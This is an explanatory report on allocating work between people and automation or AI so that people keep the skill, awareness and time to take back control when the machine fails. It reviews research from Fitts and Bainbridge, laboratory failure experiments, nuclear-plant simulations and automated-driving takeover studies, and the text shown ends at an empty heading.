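# Allocating work between people and AI so that people can take back control

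## What people need in order to take work back from a machine

Task allocation, which engineers call function allocation, means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts a machine does. Engineers began to study it around 1950 for aircraft and air-traffic control, and later for power stations and chemical plants. The same decision now comes up wherever AI writes software, reads medical images or drives a car. Most research on the subject is about how to get the best results while the machine is working. A smaller literature covers what happens when the machine fails, someone switches it off, or people stop trusting it, and they have to take back control. Taking back control means resuming, soon enough and well enough, the work that the machine was doing.

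This question has quickly become a practical one in software. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports, citing Google's chief executive, that AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve the result. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how such an arrangement could go wrong in a hypothetical organisation. Its staff use AI to maintain an important software service, and an automated analysis tool does most of the detailed checking of each change. The tool works well, so reviews get faster, fewer changes require anyone to find a fault unaided, and keeping every reviewer in practice seems less urgent. Then the tool becomes unavailable, or the software changes so that the tool can no longer reliably check part of it. The service still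 needs maintenance, and under a written policy, experienced staff will review the changes instead, but nobody has established that they still can.

People need four things in order to take work back from a machine. First, someone has to notice that the machine is no longer doing its job. This is easy when the tool is plainly down, but much harder when a scanner silently stops covering part of the code, because the code can still compile and releases carry on. People are also slow to doubt a machine that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Experts show it too, and in the research that Gan and Gan summarise, neither training nor instructions prevented it.

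The staff then have to know which changes are half finished, what the AI altered last week, and what is likely to break next. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means, and what will probably happen next. A person who has stopped following a task because a machine is doing it is "out of the loop".

They also need the skill to do the work, which here means finding and fixing a fault without help. And they need enough time to do all this before the delay causes the harm they were meant to prevent. The other requirements depend heavily on how much time they have. An engineer who has lost track of a project can read the code if given a week, and one who has lost the skill can perhaps relearn it in a few months, but a driver with a few seconds has no time to catch up on the situation or relearn a skill.

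Taking work back is harder when a machine has been doing several jobs at once. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), a review of how to divide work in teams of people and automated agents, includes the condition that each member must be able to perform every function assigned to it, and also all of them together. Even if each engineer could do any one of the AI's jobs, the team might still be unable to do all of them in the same week.

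### The productivity rule

The obvious way to divide work is to give each task to the person or machine that does it best per unit of cost. We call this the productivity rule.

Five engineers used to handle 400 routine code changes a month. Each finished 4 changes a day over 20 working days, and a day of an engineer's time cost $600, so each change cost $150. An AI system now makes the same change for $15, including checking. Under the rule, all 400 changes go to the AI, the monthly bill falls from $60,000 to $6,000, and the engineers move to other projects. A more cautious manager might keep 40 of the changes for the engineers, which gives each of them two days of practice a month. The bill is then 40 × $150 + 360 × $15 = $11,400, which is $5,400 a month, or $64,800 a year, more than if the AI made all the changes. Under the rule, all of that extra spending is waste.

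Now suppose the AI goes down for ten working days, during which 200 changes fall due and the engineers drop everything else to make them. If the five engineers have kept in practice, they still make 4 changes a day each and finish all 200. If they haven't made such a change for a year, we assume they make only 2 a day each, which leaves 100 undone. The practice is worth its cost if the harm from 100 late changes, multiplied by the yearly chance of such an outage, exceeds $64,800. The break-even harm per late change is $648 with one outage a year and $6,480 with one every ten years.

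So the rule may well give the right answer, particularly where outages are rare or delays cost little. But a manager who follows it never makes this calculation. Comparing $150 with $15 covers today's output and cost but leaves out how today's allocation affects the engineers' speed next year. The example's result depends mostly on the assumption that speed falls by half, and only evidence about real skills can replace that assumption. Singh and colleagues include the effect on later skill in an economic model, in which a firm that keeps a slower worker engaged gives up some output now and changes the skill it can draw on later.

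Current proposals for delegating work to AI agents consider more than output and cost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including cost, criticality (how bad a failure would be), how easily someone can verify the result, and reversibility. Reversibility there refers to the effects of the task. A draft email is easy to discard, for example, while a financial trade is hard to undo. Reversing the allocation itself is a separate matter, which depends on whether the people who handed over the drafting could still write the email themselves.

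### Fitts's list and its warnings

The productivity rule goes back to a well-known report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), in which Fitts and nine other psychologists considered what people and machines should each do in future air-traffic control. Their answer included eleven comparisons between people and machines, now usually called the Fitts list.

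| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising visual and sound patterns | Repeating routine work |
| Improvising and varying their methods | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Keeping a large store of knowledge for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
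| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and the other psychologists were more careful than their list, which, read literally, is an instruction to automate whatever appears in the right-hand column and leave people the rest. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They also treated the division of work as partly a question of money, and supposed that for any fixed budget some mix of people and machines would be the most efficient. This is an early form of the productivity rule.

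The same chapter contains most of the objections to it. A pilot who relies too heavily on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the ability to land by hand. A controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. People get bored and inattentive when they have little to do, so Fitts urged great caution in assuming that they could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. The chapter even recommends the reverse, with machines monitoring people and blocking dangerous mistakes. But it mentions maintaining skill only as one more criterion for judging equipment, and adds that the group had not considered the problem directly.

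Engineers kept using the list for decades, but its column of tasks that people do better has been getting shorter. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of methods for nuclear power plants, AI and related technologies now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human, and the two-column comparison may no longer have a role in future decisions. Yet the US nuclear regulator's 2012 guidance on allocation still rests mainly on a technical report from 1983. If machines become better at nearly everything, a designer who compares only performance has almost no reason to leave people any work, even if the plant would badly need them when the machines fail.

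### How much of a task to hand over

A designer can divide a task between a person and a machine instead of giving it wholly to either. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, describes ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Near the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level up, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts on its own and decides whether to tell anyone.

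*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level of automation at each stage. One coding tool might only collect error reports, another might also work out the probable cause, a third might propose a repair, and a fourth might install the repair without asking. The term "degree of automation" covers both dimensions and refers to how much of a task the machine does across all four stages.

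These distinctions matter for taking back control because people keep practising and following the parts of a task that stay with them. An engineer who receives a diagnosis still has to design the repair, while one who receives a finished repair only has to click to accept it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved, aware of the situation and better able to cope. The proposal reflects a suspicion that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails, which is known as the routine-failure trade-off or the lumberjack effect.

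### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had prompted calls to remove error-prone operators from such systems altogether. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counts Bainbridge's paper among those that explained why this would make matters worse.

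The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, a more or less arbitrary collection. The two important ones are checking that the automatic system works properly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of timing and of how hard to push, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may have become a novice again. When they take over, they may set the plant swinging and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their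 own misjudged adjustment. They also have to correct the swings, which adds work. This happens when something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter load.

Operators also need knowledge to handle unusual faults, because they have to invent a response. Bainbridge points out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. This knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on what worked, so classroom teaching without practice is not enough.

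People also need to understand the current state of the process. A person controlling a plant by hand has already drawn conclusions about what the process is doing and what it will do next, and these are more useful than the instrument readings. They take time to form, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has not formed these conclusions and acts on minimal information.

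Bainbridge gives two reasons to doubt that watching a machine keeps the operator in touch with what it is doing. First, experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Second, if a company installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, faster and more accurately, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and has no good basis for doing so, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task." The automatic system can also hide a developing fault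 by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand before. The plants depended on skills learned that way, which the next generation of operators would have had no chance to acquire.

Bainbridge's argument is well reasoned and has been influential, but the evidence for it is weaker. Strauch found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016, and judged that the problems it describes were still unresolved. Bainbridge drew on a few scattered studies and on personal knowledge, including of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The paper does not give the size of the losses or how fast they set in.

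Some of the studies it cites also found benefits from automation. In a cockpit simulator with many things to attend to at once, overall control was better with an autopilot than without. Pilots in another study reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think. Automating part of the work can therefore help people deal with trouble, as long as the automated part still works.

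### Losing the picture and losing the skill

Bainbridge's operator loses several easily confused things at once. Operators can lose situation awareness within seconds or minutes of a lapse in attention, but they regain it fairly quickly if their skills are intact and they have a chance to look around. For example, an airline captain with twenty years of experience flying by hand who has been chatting while the autopilot flies has lost situation awareness but is still a good pilot.

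Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It typically takes months or years, and looking at the instruments does not reverse it. It can happen even to someone who is paying close attention. A reviewer who has read every AI-written change for two years may know exactly where the project stands but be unable to write a repair. According to Gan and Gan's summary of research on skill retention, mental skills and those that demand accuracy fade faster with disuse than physical ones. If so, people may lose the ability to diagnose a problem before they lose the manual skill to fix it.

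Never-skilling occurs when a beginner does not learn a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it. It develops over a generation of trainees. An organisation may see no sign of it for some years, because older staff can still step in, and by the time they retire there may be nobody left to teach the skill.

These problems need different remedies. A better display or a longer warning helps a person who has lost track of the situation. Someone whose skills have faded needs practice. Someone who never had the skills needs specially designed training, because the ordinary job no longer provides it.

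Researchers' measurements differ in the same way. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task by hand just after the automation doing it fails or is withdrawn. In an experiment that lasts an hour or two, a drop in this performance can hardly be due to deskilling, because participants have not had time to forget much. Loss of the picture is the likelier cause. Unaided performance is the broader term for how well someone does the task without the machine's help. If it is weak in a planned test that people had time to prepare for, that is better evidence of a missing skill, although only a comparison with earlier results can show whether the person lost the skill or never had it.

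### Switching off and carrying on

An organisation can have full power to halt an AI and still have nobody who can do the work afterwards. Much discussion of control over AI concerns the power to halt it.

Bainbridge argues that where an industrial plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, it should shut itself down, and the operator's lost skill then does little harm. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can sometimes gain time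 with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can carry them out without thinking.

A coding AI is easy to switch off, but the service it maintains, like an aircraft in flight, still needs attention afterwards, because customers keep using it and new faults and security holes keep appearing. The organisation therefore needs a reserve of human ability for times when the AI cannot be used.

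Keeping people ready to take over costs money even when they aren't needed, and the better the machine, the longer they go unneeded. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in operator training, because the job itself would provide almost no practice. Retraining people only after a failure is cheaper, but training takes time to have an effect. If Gan and Gan's organisation starts retraining its reviewers on the day its checking tool fails, reviewers who have not yet been retrained will still have to review that day's changes.

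## Laboratory experiments in which the automation suddenly fails

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of a task a machine was doing, the worse people will cope when it fails. To test this, psychologists teach volunteers a simplified job, such as directing aircraft on a screen, and let them practise it by hand. The volunteers then work with a set degree of automation until, without warning, it stops or misses something. The experimenters time how long the volunteers take to fix the problem, count their errors, and compare people who had more automation with people who had less.

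Most of these experiments also record how well the work goes while the automation functions, and how hard the volunteers feel they are working. Situation awareness is harder to measure. One common method is to pause the simulation, blank the displays and ask the volunteers about the state of the simulation, such as an aircraft's altitude or whether a valve is open. Some experimenters instead infer awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong. They are likely to find that poor awareness goes with poor handling of failures, partly because the two measures overlap.

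*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports one of the first experiments to compare several degrees of automation. Volunteers made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice as a human specialist might. When the system failed, volunteers took longer to decide in the conditions that had left them less aware of the situation. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

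Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the delay was that people processed information passively because they no longer had to work anything out. Someone who only has to accept a route can skip the comparison of options that planning one requires, and may not realise what they have missed. Endsley and Kiris also considered whether people stopped paying attention, trusted the system too much, or got different feedback from it. The volunteers' reported workload didn't differ reliably between conditions, so a heavier load is unlikely to explain the delay.

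### What 18 experiments show together

Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results disagree. In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the routine-failure trade-off with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They describe the meta-analysis, which Onnasch led, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The trade-off is also called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

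Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They also ranked them by result, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

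Tau is calculated by comparing every possible pair of conditions. It is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the better result, minus the number in which it had the worse result, all divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If recovery from failure gets worse at each step up in automation, tau is (0 − 3)/3 = −1. If recovery is better with more automation in one of the three pairs, tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. A correction applies when conditions tie. The team averaged the taus of all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

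| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation | Higher / no clear change / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 |

The benefit of automation while it works is well established here, since chance alone would produce so high an average less than once in a thousand times. The evidence for losses in return-to-manual performance and situation awareness is weaker. Those averages pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. In a two-sided test, the probabilities would be about 6% and 10%.

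The averages also don't measure the size of the loss. A more automated group that recovers significantly later than another gets the same lower rank whether it was two seconds later or two minutes. A small experiment that fails to detect a real difference counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. So the meta-analysis makes it likely that more automation tends to worsen recovery in tasks like these, but a manager can't use it to estimate whether staff will work at 95% of their former speed or at half of it.

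### Who chooses the action

The team then looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They concluded that the trade-off becomes much steeper when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. In their view, people who have to choose actions themselves build up an understanding of the situation, which helps them when the automation fails.

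If the boundary is real, it gives a fairly specific rule for task allocation. Where people may have to take over, the machine can collect and interpret information, but people should keep at least some part in choosing the action and carrying it out. Losing a tool that finds a software fault and names its probable cause would then be less dangerous than losing one that writes the repair, even if an engineer has to approve every repair, because approving is not the same as choosing. An organisation whose engineers mainly approve AI-written code has already crossed the boundary, although a person signs off each change. The team did not claim that staying below the boundary is free of risk, and they found no medium degree of automation that gives the benefits without impairing recovery at all.

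However, there is little evidence for the boundary. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the average of −.90 comes from their taus of −.82 and −1. Members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis had run both experiments. The team also looked for the boundary only after seeing the results, when it is easier to find a pattern due to chance.

Other experiments support part of the rule. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes one in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task under different divisions of labour. Having the machine carry out the action gave the largest gain while everything worked, but harmed recovery when the machine failed. Yet when the machine selected the option, people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload. This fits badly with the idea that choosing is what keeps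 people aware, and suggests that carrying out the action may matter at least as much.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation whose results also favour leaving people the final step. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. But the pilot both made the last decision and acted on it, so the experiment can't show which helped. Until someone tests the two separately, a cautious designer would leave people some of the deciding and some of the acting.

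### The dispute over expert operators

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, and the tasks were much simpler than real jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had run realistic simulator studies of industrial control for twenty years, argued in 2018 that designers should not rely on models if it was doubtful that they could predict performance. Licensed operators know the plant, work in a crew and have procedures to follow, and any of these might protect them against the losses seen in students.

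Jamieson and Skraaning went on to look for the trade-off in a more realistic setting. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the equipment that relieves excess pressure in the plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and the researchers then made a valve fail to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. Their measured situation awareness increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

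Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the valve that failed belonged to the plant, while the system supporting the crew kept working throughout. The lumberjack effect is about losing that support or getting wrong advice from it. A crew with good support may well deal better with a stuck valve, and that would be consistent with the model.

They also objected to measuring awareness by having crews judge which plant readings were important. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They further objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had given little weight to the crews' own ratings, which did agree with the model. Crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

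The experiment may also have had too few crews to reveal a difference. Eight crews each worked under two conditions, and with that number a standard comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, around 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions. The experiment did not measure performance while the automation worked, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

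In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss results that show no effect, and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

The objection about what failed seems decisive on the question of taking back control. No machine failure forced the crews to resume work the machine had been doing, so we can learn little from their success with the valve about how they would have managed without their support system. The experiment is still useful for understanding a different and probably common situation, in which the plant is in trouble but the support system works. The missing measure of routine performance matters less, because we don't need it to find out whether more automation made the crews perform worse when something went wrong.

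Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger argument about how little evidence there is from experts. The 2014 meta-analysis included only three experiments with experts, who were pilots, air traffic controllers or operators of unmanned aircraft. One of these, a 2005 air traffic control experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, showed no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. This is too little evidence to establish the trade-off among professionals, or to show that the effect is trivial, since a small experiment can easily miss an effect large enough to matter. The obvious next step would be an experiment in which licensed operators lose the support system itself, with enough crews to estimate the size of the change.

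Skraaning (2024) has since moved towards such a test, presenting plans in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* for a laboratory where individual operators face automation failures in a simulator of a small modular reactor. The planned experiments concern what Skraaning calls systemic failures, such as two automatic systems working against each other, or one that keeps operating beyond its limits without warning. An operator would probably find such failures harder to recognise than a screen that has gone blank.

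### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test. In it, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Their job included finding conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that are going to pass too close to each other.

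Half of the students had automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. These students had to judge which pairs would come too close, and then act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, it dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six without giving a warning.

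Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed. One aircraft in the simulation flew at 510 knots, and at that speed a plane covers 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, about a third of the minimum separation of five miles. The difference in time was just under half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a small to medium effect. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts that they resolved.

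This is better evidence for the boundary between analysis and choice than the two experiments behind the average of −.90, because the two degrees of automation it compared were on opposite sides of that boundary. But we can't tell whether choosing the action or carrying it out kept people quicker, because students in the group with less automation did both.

The delay was also mostly in noticing the conflict, which required students to realise that the automation had missed something and work out where the aircraft were heading. To resolve the conflict, they only had to select the two aircraft, and the simulation then moved one out of the way. A real controller would also have to choose a safe new height and tell the pilots, and this experiment would not detect any loss of skill at those steps.

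Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, or how well the students detected conflicts while the automation was working, so the experiment shows only one side of the trade-off. Six delays of 12.1 seconds, one for each failure, add up to 73 seconds. The higher automation would make up that time if it saved just over 3 seconds on each of the 24 conflicts it handled correctly, and it may well have saved more. But total time is a poor measure of harm, because a delay is harmless if the aircraft are still far apart but may kill hundreds of people if they aren't. A designer has to know how much time people will have when the automation fails, as well as how much they will lose.

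The researchers also tested whether people's state of mind predicted a poor recovery. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict were about 1.75 times lower. Greater fatigue also predicted worse results.

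The findings on trust were less consistent. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), people with average or high trust recovered more slowly after their trust had risen. In the 2025 experiment, a rise in trust was associated with a better chance of resolving the missed conflict, and not with slower recovery. Engineers could in principle build a system that hands work back to people when their ratings suggest they are losing track of the situation, but these results don't show how it should respond to changes in trust.

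### Handing the task back for ten minutes

A much older experiment tried a simpler remedy, giving people the automated task back for a short time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine instruments, and they were supposed to notice when the automation failed.

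In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. In another, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants left the task to the automation throughout.

During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were bad at detecting its failures. Both groups that had received the task back for ten minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. Those ten minutes were only a ninth of the total time. Giving the task back only to those who needed it also worked, and would require even less manual work.

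Ten minutes of doing the task manually may have helped by reminding people what normal and abnormal readings look like, or the change of routine may have made them more alert. The results fit both explanations because the comparison groups had no interruption. If the second is right, another change of activity might work as well as manual practice. The observation period after the manual spell also lasted only about 40 minutes, too short to show how often people would need such a spell in an eight-hour shift, let alone over a year.

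*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis on a similar idea, gives less reason for optimism. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task that alternated between manual and automated periods, with the automated share ranging from none to all of the time. This share had little effect on their situation awareness or performance compared with the degree of automation, though it did change their workload. This suggests that what people do during automated periods matters more than how often they work manually.

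The two results need not conflict. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy measured whether people noticed failures of the automation, while the thesis measured awareness and performance on the main task more generally. Short periods of manual control may help people notice failures but do little for their general awareness or performance on the main task. Neither experiment tested whether these periods preserve the skill to do the work, so neither is evidence for scheduling manual practice for that purpose.

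### Minutes in the laboratory and years at work

The students in the 2025 air traffic control experiment had just under two hours of instruction and manual practice, then worked with the automation for an hour and a half. That is too short for deskilling, so the 12 seconds almost certainly reflect poorer awareness of the traffic. Recent experiments can be even shorter. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, an air traffic control experiment published in 2026, participants spent eight minutes with high automation, eight with low automation and eight with high automation that malfunctioned.

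Experiments with beginners could miss large losses among experts, because beginners cannot show the decline that Bainbridge described in operators who spend a long time watching an automated plant. But experts might also recover much faster than students after losing track of the situation, because they know where to look. The laboratory results could therefore understate or overstate the losses in a real workplace, and the experiments do not show which.

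The failures are unrealistic too. In the 2025 experiment the automation missed something every 15 minutes on average, and one conflict in five. People often overlook the first failure but do better with later ones because they have learned to expect them. With a machine that fails once a year, nearly every failure is effectively a first one. Experienced staff also often know the conditions in which their tools are unreliable, whereas participants can't learn to predict failures that the experimenters have placed at random.

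Most of these experiments measure how people respond in the first seconds or minutes after the automation fails. In the 2025 experiment, the automation resumed immediately after each miss, so the students never had to do the whole job for long. The results are therefore most relevant when people have very little time, as when a driver has to take back control of a car. They are less relevant to an outage that lasts for days, when people have time to catch up and their output depends mainly on whether they can still do the work. Measuring that requires testing the unaided skill of people who have worked with automation for months or years, as some researchers have done with airline pilots.

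## Simulator experiments on handing a car back to its driver

Some cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film. When the car approaches something it can't handle, such as a stretch of road without lane markings, it issues a takeover request. This is usually a sound and a message on the dashboard, sometimes with a vibration. The driver then has a limited time, which researchers call the time budget, to take back control.

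A driver may be reading a magazine at 70 mph when the car signals them to take over. They have to notice the sound, work out what it means, look up, put the magazine down, and get their hands and feet back on the controls. They also have to find out what is around the car, why it signaled, and what is about to happen. Then they must decide whether to brake or steer, and do it without swerving. They are not driving about as well as someone who had been driving all along until the car is moving steadily again.

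Most experiments measure only the early part of this sequence. In them, takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, commonly turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

### How long drivers take to act

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Nearly all took place in simulators, and only five used real cars. The average takeover time across 520 sets of conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

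To find out what causes such differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver has a larger time budget | +1.35 s |
| Driver has their eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
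| Driver is taking over for the second time, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request includes a sound, instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take back control more slowly when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their position first, instead of acting as fast as they can. Drivers can therefore be slow because they are careful or fast because they are panicking.

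Drivers do better on a second attempt, which suggests that the averages are too optimistic for real roads. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the measurements come from people who had just practised. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that the slowest drivers determine the risk of a crash, and warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe to give drivers.

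Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied how widely drivers' takeover times vary when nothing is urgent. Twenty-six people drove a simulated car at 70 mph on a motorway in normal conditions. While the car drove itself, they either watched the road or read a newspaper, and at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds it prompted them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 metres during the slowest. Drivers who were reading were slower, and their times varied more.

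The slowest driver may have been able to act sooner, because there was no reason to hurry. But Eriksson and Stanton make a good case that designers should allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one. They also warn that a short time budget, such as seven seconds, could make drivers swerve or brake hard in a routine handover, endangering others on the road.

### How long drivers need to be ready

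On average, more than two-thirds of the time that researchers recommend giving drivers to take back control comes after the driver has started to steer or brake. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments behind these recommendations, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, which left an average of 6 seconds.

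Even this much time may be too little for drivers to understand the traffic around them. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other vehicles' speeds relative to their own.

The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), which describes that experiment, also reports a larger one carried out for the British government. Ninety-seven drivers each took over eight times in one of two simulators, after a few minutes of activities such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris on a phone or pretending to eat popcorn. Some drivers took more than ten seconds to take control. Eye-tracking showed that after being asked to take over, they mostly watched the road and the speedometer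 and rarely looked in the mirrors.

Drivers who had been using a phone often kept using it after they took over. Their takeover times were shorter because they didn't stop to put the phone away. This would have looked like good performance if the researchers had measured only takeover time. They had told participants to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", and thought this vague instruction probably contributed to the inconsistent behaviour.

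### Drivers who overrate their readiness

Drivers may also feel ready when they are not. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people travelled about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. When the car drove itself, they rated their own situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, including predictable ones, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

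George Nasser, who led the study, thinks drivers pay less attention to the automation as they come to trust it. Nasser cites a fatal 2016 crash in the United States as an extreme case. A Tesla's Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes, during which the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. The system failed to respond to a truck crossing the car's path, and the driver did not intervene.

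Downes doesn't report how long the delay was in the simulator, so the experiment is better evidence that drivers misjudge themselves than of how dangerous this is. It is still a reason not to let people decide whether they are fit to take over. In the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, people's ratings of their workload and fatigue did help predict poor recovery. People may be better at noticing that they are tired or busy than that they have missed something.

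### Failures without a warning

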